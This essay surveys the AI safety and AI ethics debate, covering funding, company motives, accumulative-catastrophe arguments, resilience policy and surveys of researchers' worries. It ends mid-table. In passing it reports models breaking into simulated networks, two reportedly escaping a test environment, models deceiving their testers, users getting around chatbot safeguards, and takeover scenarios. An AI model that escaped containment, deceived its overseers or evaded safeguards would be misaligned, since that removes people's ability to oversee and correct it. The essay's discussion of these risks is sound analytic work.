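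In the same dataset, funding for governance, which includes policy research and institutes, started much lower but rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, had wealthy backers. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave it about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, cites a press report that the institute received over $600 million to address existential risk from AI. That donation was in cryptocurrency, which is hard to sell in such quantities. One rough estimate on the page of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* assumes that the institute could sell it for $300 million and spend the money over ten years.

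*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also argues that policymakers are more concerned than the arguments justify. It disputes recent versions of one of the two main arguments, that an AI system with almost any goal would seek power. If the philosophical case is weak, something else must explain why it persuaded so many people, and money is an obvious candidate.

But donors did not fund every kind of warning equally. Ahmed says the people who want to stop AI development altogether are not particularly well funded. Much of the money went to researchers who work with AI companies or hope to join them. Transformer raises the separate concern that donors, researchers and company staff live in the same few cities and are often friends or partners, so they may mistake agreement within the group for evidence.

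### The companies' interests

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk helped technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation, and that it let a small and very similar group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who leads the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". Her institute republished part of the editorial.

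Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, set out the business motives more fully in Undark in 2023. He thought that most signatories of the extinction statement, some of them his friends, were sincere, but he argued that worrying about extinction cost their companies little. A company has to spend money and perhaps give up sales to reduce bias, job losses or energy use, whereas Calo expected it to address a hypothetical risk of extinction by funding some workshops, "vague whitepapers" and friendly university laboratories. He argued that the warnings also advertised the product, since a technology that might end humanity must be very powerful, and a business that ignored it might fall behind.

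Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made a similar argument in *Scientific American* that August. They accused company laboratories of publishing poor research that drew regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios and away from wrongful arrests, surveillance and sexual deepfakes.

Critics disagree about what rules the companies want. Some say that large developers favour strict licensing because small competitors could not afford the lawyers and tests. Others, including Ahmed, say that companies want to regulate themselves, for example by hiring people to find dangerous prompts. These accounts predict opposite behaviour, and Sam Altman provided evidence for both in May 2023. He asked American senators to create an agency that would license powerful models, then warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the European Union's rules were too burdensome. Perhaps he wanted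 only rules that his company could meet. But that explanation is hard to test, because it fits both support for regulation and opposition to it.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and all three companies kept the weights of their best models private. Meta's leaders did not sign, and Meta had the most to lose from limits on open-weight models. One would expect this pattern if companies followed their interests, but also if they followed the views of their leading scientists, because Meta's LeCun had long thought such fears exaggerated.

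Calo's prediction about cost has proved only partly right. None of the leading laboratories paused, but Biden's order later imposed reporting duties on them, and some now delay or restrict models that reach danger thresholds the laboratories set themselves. Calo also saw "no obvious path" from the models of 2023 to a system that could evade human control. Since then, models have broken into undefended simulated company networks, and two reportedly escaped a closed testing environment. Companies would therefore now have reasons to warn about loss of control even if the warnings did not help sales.

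Transformer compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which denied that its products were dangerous. AI companies instead say that theirs could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build them before someone worse does. A company's public statements would be much the same whether it believed this argument or used it cynically.

### The charge of ideology

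On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues responded to the pause letter, which had cited their critique of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They traced the fear to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology.

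Longtermists often reason from the number of people who might live in the future. If 10 trillion people would live as long as humanity survives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10 million lives on average, more than most efforts to help people alive today would. Gebru and colleagues objected that this reasoning leads people to ignore workers whom AI companies exploit, artists whose work they take, and the concentration of power in a few firms. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which is too strong, since it included questions about propaganda and lost jobs.

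In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres extended the criticism to the whole effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism (using technology to enhance human beings), effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the movements to Anglo-American eugenics and argue that their followers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

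Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, uses this history to explain why AI safety researchers rarely treat racism as a catastrophe. She quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that after extinction all other issues would "cease to even matter". She also notes that most companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

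The history of these movements may explain what some early advocates cared about, but it is weaker evidence about people who joined later. Ahmed found that some of her interviewees were neither effective altruists nor longtermists. People can fear extinction without considering future generations, because it would kill everyone now alive. The theory also covers both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to stop, so it cannot easily explain why a particular person chose one side.

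### Replies to the critics

An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. A company that sells smoke alarms gains when people fear fires, but fires are still a real danger. Motives matter more when someone asks to be believed on authority. The extinction statement listed signatories but gave no argument, so readers had good reason to ask what those signatories stood to gain.

The concern is also much older than the companies. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might dominate people. But Wang thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk" now serve particular commercial and political interests, as when American officials use them to justify competition with China.

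Some people, including Hinton, Leike and Coxon, gave up good jobs to issue warnings. Their resignations are evidence that they were sincere, though not that they were right. They are weaker evidence about the executives who signed the statement and stayed. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* suggested that executives who believed the danger was close should hand their systems over to national governments, but none of them did.

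AI ethics researchers also have funders and employers. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, began with grants from large foundations. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said the pause letter's narrative benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. But she worked for Hugging Face, which gains when people share models openly. If funding discredits warnings about societal-scale risk, it should also count against warnings from AI ethics researchers.

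### What the order of events rules out

The 2018 report on malicious use and the arguments that AI could cause human extinction both came before the public could use generative AI tools. The ideas therefore cannot have come from wide public access, nor could companies have invented them to sell chatbots, although companies may have found them useful later.

Money came early as well, but for years it did not bring mass attention. In February 2021, after six years of grants from Open Philanthropy, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still called AI safety a "nascent" community without a conference of its own. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had only about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022. That November, the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange ended the FTX Future Fund, a major donor to the field, shortly before the launch of ChatGPT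 brought the field a worldwide audience.

The public letters, Hinton's resignation and the Bletchley summit all followed ChatGPT and GPT-4 within a year. Large government grants, including about $159 million for the British institute and its predecessor, also came after these releases, so they cannot explain the attention of early 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which then increased concern about existential risk.

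That sequence fits the dates, but it does not show that ChatGPT would have had the same effect without the advocates. They already had organisations, arguments and well-known supporters when journalists and ministers began asking what the new systems meant. LeCun saw the same systems as Hinton and Bengio and was not alarmed, so the systems alone did not determine what people concluded about them. The two explanations also overlap, because Open Philanthropy's $30 million helped fund OpenAI years before it built ChatGPT.

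### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Records of individual careers would help most. If researchers usually voiced concern before they received a grant or joined a funded programme, donors were mainly supporting people who already agreed with them. If concern usually came afterwards, recruitment explains more of the turn. One could also compare universities where funded AI safety groups existed before November 2022 with similar universities that had none. If concern rose by a similar amount at both after ChatGPT's release, that would favour the capability explanation.

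The collapse of the FTX Future Fund allows another test, because its grantees lost money for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers could check whether these grantees left the field more often than people with other donors.

Existing figures suggest that money mattered more for policy than for technical research. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that governance funding rose ahead of publications. In interpretability, the study of how models work internally, papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025 with only about $1 million in itemised grants. The grant total excludes what companies spend on their own researchers, which may be far more.

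Non-technical staff also grew faster than technical staff, according to estimates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600 between 2022 and 2025, while other staff grew from 100 to 500. Most of this growth came after ChatGPT, but donors were paying for many of the new jobs, so the totals are consistent with either ChatGPT or donor money driving the turn. Learning more would require knowing who advised ministers in 2023 and who had trained and paid those advisers.

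*What's wrong with grantmaking* predicts that employees who grow rich from Anthropic's and OpenAI's share sales will give some of the money to AI safety. If they do, donations to the advocates would depend directly on the companies' commercial success, which may make future data harder to interpret.

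## The case against choosing between present harm and catastrophe

In 2023 Hinton told CNN that his fears about human extinction were different from Gebru's concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious". *Nature*'s editorial separated the same two subjects, but put present harms first. Some researchers reject the choice between them. They argue that present harms could build up into a catastrophe, that both kinds of harm belong in one field of research, or that the same defences would help against both. They disagree with one another, most sharply about whether governments should restrict access to powerful AI.

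### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by Bostrom's paperclip machine, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken the economy, politics and public trust over years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

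Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Forgeries have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who have learned to distrust everything cannot cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

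The story shows how familiar harms might combine, but its trigger seems too large to support the argument. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, whereas simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for almost any society.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that those civilisations were far less connected than today's, and that COVID-19 quickly turned from a regional outbreak into a worldwide emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but the world also recovered from the worst of it. Some people think such interconnected harms are impossible to track. She answers that governments need better monitoring, much as financial regulators watch for trouble spreading between banks. She does not say how anyone would know that a society was close to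 collapse.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar idea into three claims, which makes it easier to see where someone might disagree:

- **Harms.** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- **Interaction.** Together, these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **Catastrophe.** The combined damage will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

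As an example of interaction, suppose a disinformation campaign against vaccines would kill 10 people in a normal year, and a laboratory outbreak would kill 1,000 people in a country that trusted its doctors. If both happen at once and 5,000 people die because they refuse the vaccine, the interaction accounts for 3,990 of the deaths.

Bales assumes a fairly ordinary future in which no single government or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. Even so, he thinks some harms could make society worse at dealing with all the others. Repeated emergencies could exhaust hospitals and officials, as COVID-19 did in Britain. Rich people with private doctors and gated homes might not notice the damage, or might see little reason to repair it. Unlike Kasirzadeh's argument, his does not require a final shock, because a permanent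 dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### From automation to permanent dictatorship

Several of Bales's harms fit together into one chain:

1. AI replaces workers, and income moves from wages to the owners of capital.
2. Inequality causes unrest, which makes governments less able to act.
3. Alienated people more readily believe AI-generated disinformation, so the public cannot agree on what has gone wrong.
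4. Weakened institutions fail to stop a few companies, states or rulers from using AI to gather power.
5. Those people use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep power permanently.

The first link is plausible but far from certain. Automation can also raise demand for workers by increasing productivity and creating new jobs, as computers did with IT support. Bales notes that wages could still fall for a time while people learn new skills.

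He bases the second link on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In their accounts, inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite, and those who fail may try to overthrow it with the support of an angry public. This has happened in societies without AI, though inequality does not always lead to revolt.

There is little direct evidence for the third link. Language models can now write text roughly as persuasive as what people write, but Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far. He suggests that alienation makes people more susceptible to disinformation but cites no study of this. The chain may not need this link, however, because a weak government might fail to act even if the public agreed about the problem.

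The fourth link begins with an existing imbalance, in which a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China, develop most of the leading models. There is some tension between a government too weak to regulate companies and one strong enough to control everybody. Bales suggests that weakness might come first and make a coup easier, or that some states might grow weaker while others grow stronger.

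The fifth link is the weakest. Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, soldiers refused orders or foreign armies invaded. Weapons that need no soldiers would remove the second of these checks, but quarrels over succession and foreign rivals would remain. Bales says only that concentrated power might last "a long time", whereas an existential catastrophe has to be permanent.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the first four links had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of reaching extreme concentration of power would be about 41%. If the last link had a 10% chance, the chance of permanent dictatorship would be about 4%. Someone who doubts the last link can still take most of the argument seriously, because even a few decades of tyranny would harm very many people. Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading, which she calls accumulative catastrophic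 risk.

Harms may also limit one another. A dramatic accident could lead to strict regulation that prevents later ones. Bales leaves such effects aside, along with most of AI's benefits, because he is studying how things could go badly, much as NASA studies the ways a mission could fail. He claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely.

His model also gives people who fear an AI takeover a reason to care about inequality and disinformation. If governments and companies have already handed most decisions to AI systems, those systems need less ability to seize control, and a divided society would be slower to stop them. A similar view has reached policymakers. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) describes AI's risks as systemic, meaning that they arise from interactions among technical capabilities,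 institutions and infrastructure. It contrasts these risks with the separate technologies for which governments designed arms control and export rules.

### One field for every harm

If present harms and catastrophes are connected, it seems odd for separate communities to study them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition that would include both. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. By this standard, *Gender Shades* is AI safety research, and so is work on privacy or on the theft of artists' pictures for training data.

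Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but do not follow it in practice. For example, a researcher might say that AI safety covers all harm but treat a paper on bias as marginal. These habits matter because the boundaries of a field affect what newcomers read, who works together and which experts politicians consult.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering. They ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, as well as what people mean by the term. They favour the broad meaning because it would encourage people to judge each project by its merits, whichever community produced it. Some methods already help with both present harm and catastrophe. Research on how a model works internally may reveal that it is deceiving its testers. It may also reveal discrimination, which on some definitions depends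 partly on how a program reaches its decisions.

They would probably object to Britain's decision in 2025 to leave bias out of the AI Security Institute's work. But the government assigned work on bias to other programmes, and dividing up the work need not mean that one part is unimportant.

Emily Bender (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces and generate text. If these have little in common, a field devoted to all the harms of "AI" may not be much more useful than one devoted to all the harms of machines. In a 2023 post that OODA Loop republished, she also called it "ahistorical" to speak of a "schism" between ethics and safety. The word suggests that a united group had split, but the two communities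 had largely separate origins. Their separate origins do not prevent them from working together now.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, thinks the conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings, chiefly the belief that they must compete for a fixed amount of attention and money. Interest in one field could instead bring more attention and money to the whole subject, although whether it has done so is an empirical question. He also considers "near-term" and "long-term" misleading names for the two sets of concerns, because many experts now expect the supposedly long-term dangers within years.

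In a 2024 draft of the chapter, Häggström recalled how quickly ChatGPT's users got around its safeguards to obtain racist slurs or instructions for making drugs. Within two weeks of the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander had argued that this should unite people who wanted less racist AI with people who feared AI would kill them, because neither group would get what it wanted until companies could control their models.

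Häggström wants the two communities to work together against "accelerationists", who think excessive caution is the greater danger. But people do not always choose the allies he recommends. In a June 2023 public debate on whether AI posed an existential risk, LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Tegmark.

That question is difficult for anyone who blames the dispute on misunderstanding, because the two sides disagree about the world and clearer terms would not settle it. Häggström calls it a core issue and quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who dismissed existential risk as a "ghost story". He concedes that there is a strong case for spending the money on something else if she is right, but attempts to silence AI safety researchers could be disastrous if she is wrong.

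Häggström finds the ethicists' counterarguments weak, so he looks for psychological explanations. He suggests that people who repeatedly open their talks with jokes about the *Terminator* films may come to believe that the subject is silly. He admits that this is speculation, and it will persuade only those who already agree that the ethicists lack good arguments.

Agreement about the facts would not settle priorities either. Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two projects. One would prevent 100 wrongful arrests, and the other might slightly reduce a small chance of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition puts both projects in the same category but does not help the foundation choose. They recommend judging each project on its merits, but people disagree about how much an uncertain catastrophe should count.

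### Defences against many harms

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor avoid part of this problem by looking for defences that would help against many harms. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects will probably take decades to appear. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

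Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from people's decisions to adopt those products. A hospital could buy an excellent diagnostic program years before it has trained its staff, changed its procedures and settled who is liable for mistakes. They argue that harsh measures designed for superintelligence would do damage, for instance by increasing inequality, if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

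Their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. A hospital with spare generators and paper copies of its records, for example, could keep working after a cyberattack, an AI failure or a storm. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the four kinds of measure they propose. The first protects democratic institutions, the second builds the technical and political skills that defence requires, the third would help however AI developed, and the fourth assumes that people remain in control.

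Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous models from spreading. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023 illustrates the problem. They argue that governments have invested little in resilience because it requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, and because restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society.

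Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, place more emphasis on rapid technical progress. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and say that some of the industry's fiercest critics assume the same. They also criticise people who see the obstacles but want to protect existing institutions from change.

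Medicine is their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make trials faster, rather than taking the delay as proof that AI will change little, as some people do. They are also testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, but agents could still speed up research a great deal by doing parts of it.

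Kasirzadeh supports distributed monitoring for accumulating harms, but for decisive risks she also wants central international controls similar to those on nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that approach for AI, partly because it would concentrate power. Häggström writes in a draft that safety researchers increasingly feel they may need to slow AI development as well as make AI systems safer. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

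Bales's model raises a different problem for resilience, which depends on competent officials, working institutions and a public that can agree on facts. A polycrisis would wear these down. If the damage came before governments had invested in defences, they might no longer be able to build them. Bales therefore suggests protecting society's ability to cooperate and preventing extreme concentrations of power. Narayanan seems more confident. In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, he answered a question about readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

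### If there is no time to recover

Critics of the resilience approach think AI could advance too fast for institutions to respond. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The group thinks AI could begin to improve itself within two to ten years, which would overturn those limits. Resilience also depends partly on recovering from harm and learning from it. A bank can do this after a fraud by repaying the victims and changing its procedures, but no one could do it after human extinction.

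*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. A new pathogen could spread around the world in weeks, while the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and test. Better ventilation, stocks of good masks and routine wastewater testing would help from the first day of an outbreak, including a natural one. But somebody has to pay for these measures beforehand, and they might not be enough against a pathogen designed to evade them.

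Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, doubt that institutions are keeping up even with existing technology. They argue that destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones, so every invention brings a period in which people do not yet know how to handle the damage. They think society can no longer reliably absorb these shocks. Their examples include social media and junk food, which did their harm over many years, so these examples are better evidence for accumulating harm than for sudden catastrophe.

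Speed is also a problem for people who want to restrict AI, because treaties are slow and open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. A sufficiently sudden event could defeat both restrictions and resilience, so both depend on some warning. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists measures that both sides can support. Governments would keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, require developers to be transparent and undergo independent audits, and prevent AI from improving itself without monitoring. That monitoring could give governments some of the time they need to prepare.

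## Did AI researchers change what they study and fear?

Some of the best-known AI researchers became more alarmed in 2023, but the rest may not have. More than 350 people signed that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By comparison, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, counted 165,226 people who wrote AI papers that appeared on a single preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024.

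The claim that the field turned from fairness to catastrophe could mean any of three things:

- People changed subject. Someone who tested hiring programs for bias in 2020 now tests whether models deceive their supervisors.
- Newcomers mostly joined one side. The fairness researchers carried on, but most new students chose AI safety.
- Only the public voices changed. Researchers do and think much the same as before, while the ones who talk to journalists and ministers say more about extinction.

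Newcomers can change a field's balance even if nobody already in it changes subject. Suppose 500 people study fairness and 500 study catastrophe, and then 1,000 newcomers all choose catastrophe. Fairness researchers fall from half the field to a quarter, though their number hasn't changed.

### Greatest worries

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London sent a survey to 99,516 authors, chosen at random from their list. They ended up with 4,260 usable responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories and could put one answer into as many as three. These are some of the results:

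| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Bias | Unfair results from algorithms | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values | 4.0% |
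| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |

The most common worry was that people would use AI to do harm, but no worry came close to a majority. Slightly more people named bias than existential risk. If researchers in general had shifted their concern from fairness to catastrophe, existential risk would probably be well ahead. The shares for all the categories add up to about 137% because many answers fell into more than one.

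O'Donovan and colleagues round the figure for existential risk to 3% and offer it as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in the media and in policy. That figure depends on how they divided the categories. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. The figure for bias would also grow if it included inequality (3.8%).

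The malicious use category does not record how much harm people had in mind, so a researcher who feared that terrorists would design a virus could be in the same row as one who feared spam. The 3.4% is therefore a fair measure of how many people named extinction or something like it as their greatest worry, but not of how many feared mass deaths. Malicious use is also hard to separate from misuse. One sample answer under misuse is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malice than carelessness.

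The coder who sorted most of the answers for RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories. After spending a summer reading thousands of answers, the coder's main impression was that researchers' concerns were "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded than the extinction narratives suggest".

The survey's reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started it, but the 4,260 usable responses came from only 4.3% of those invited. Because 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, people at the leading companies probably had little influence on the totals. The survey was in English and closed in July 2024, before the models and incidents that revived the debate about extinction in 2026.

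Respondents' worries varied with their gender and their expectations of the technology. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of those, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not agree. Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. How common each worry is in a field can therefore change when different people join, even if no one changes their mind.

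### Asking for a probability

The best-known survey of AI researchers gives a much more alarming impression. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run it four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. The survey asked some of the respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because some people gave very high figures.

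Other respondents were asked specifically about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was higher, at 10%. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from all of them together. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a particular danger seems to have made extinction easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

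These results are compatible with O'Donovan's. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually end humanity and also be sure that it is already filling the internet with forgeries. She would answer "5%" when asked for the probability of extinction, but "fake news" when asked what worries her most. Based on answers like hers, one newspaper could report that researchers see a real risk of extinction, and another that hardly any of them worry about it.

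Asking respondents for the probability of extinction raises the subject even with those who would not have thought of it, and does not show how much they care about it. Asking for their single greatest worry leaves out all their other worries, including ones they take very seriously.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its questions leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said he regretted taking part and complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that it is important to know what most of these researchers think. In AI Impacts'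 *FAQ*, she argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

Grace and her colleagues warn against reading the numbers as reliable forecasts. They cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates, and the answers to differently worded questions were nearly a million times apart. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be harder to sway, but a median of 5% is still a rough indication of concern at best.

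The 2023 survey also included a question closer to O'Donovan's. Grace and colleagues listed 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next (79%), followed by dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations (73%) and worse economic inequality (71%). False information again ranked high, but respondents could rate each danger separately, and most were also worried about catastrophic misuse.

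### Before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts had asked many of the same questions in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so its surveys can be used to compare answers from before and after the public began to use these tools.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of the same through loss of control | 10% | 10% |
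| Mean chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Share of people who put that outcome at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |

Within 14 months, the researchers brought forward their forecast for human-level machines by 13 years. But their fear of extinction did not increase, and by one measure it fell. Bengio seems to have reacted differently from the average respondent. He also shortened his forecast after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, but he became alarmed.

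The comparison also shows that many researchers already gave extinction a noticeable chance before the 2023 letters.

These results call for caution. In 2022, only 149 people answered the first question and 162 the second, compared with 1,321 and 661 a year later. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, although Grace and colleagues found no sign that this made much difference. About 15% of those invited took part. The researchers also did not follow the same individuals, so growing fear in one group could have cancelled out declining fear in another.

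Despite concern about extinction, respondents generally did not think alignment was more valuable to work on now than other problems, though just over half called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, only slightly more than in 2022. About 35% would have felt most optimistic if AI progress slowed down, and about 38% if it sped up. When Grace and colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstanding the research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

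AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Later surveys of narrower groups

More recent surveys have mostly covered specialists or people with a particular interest in the subject. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts on AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

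The experts ranked 24 risks differently depending on the question. When they rated the severity of harm over the next five years, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first. When they chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, while everyone chose their top concerns from the full list.

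They also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The definition of catastrophe was much wider than in the AI Impacts survey, which helps explain why this result sounds far worse than anything in that survey. More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally serious damage to things like democracy all counted, so a very expensive wave of fraud could qualify even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues had planned to set the financial limit at $10 billion, but raised it because some existing harms already cost more than that every year.

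The panel was not meant to represent AI researchers as a whole. Its members specialised in AI risk, and some had volunteered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much such self-selection can matter. Before a Harvard University event on the existential risk of AI, attendees answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median estimate was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced since the survey, but people who think the risk is high are also more likely to attend such an event.

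A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* made a similar complaint about a poll at a gathering of the AI safety community. The reader wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had then given them memos that promoted some of those views.

IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of people who work in national security, fielded between April and July 2026. Of these respondents, 72% put misuse by adversaries among the three greatest AI threats to the United States, more than chose any other threat. This is unsurprising given their jobs, but deliberate misuse also came first when O'Donovan's researchers named one worry and when the Delphi panel chose three.

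### Counting papers

Researchers may not work on what they worry about, so their publications provide a separate test. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes, two of which were "AI safety" and "ethics and fairness".

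| Year | AI safety papers | All other papers | Safety's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
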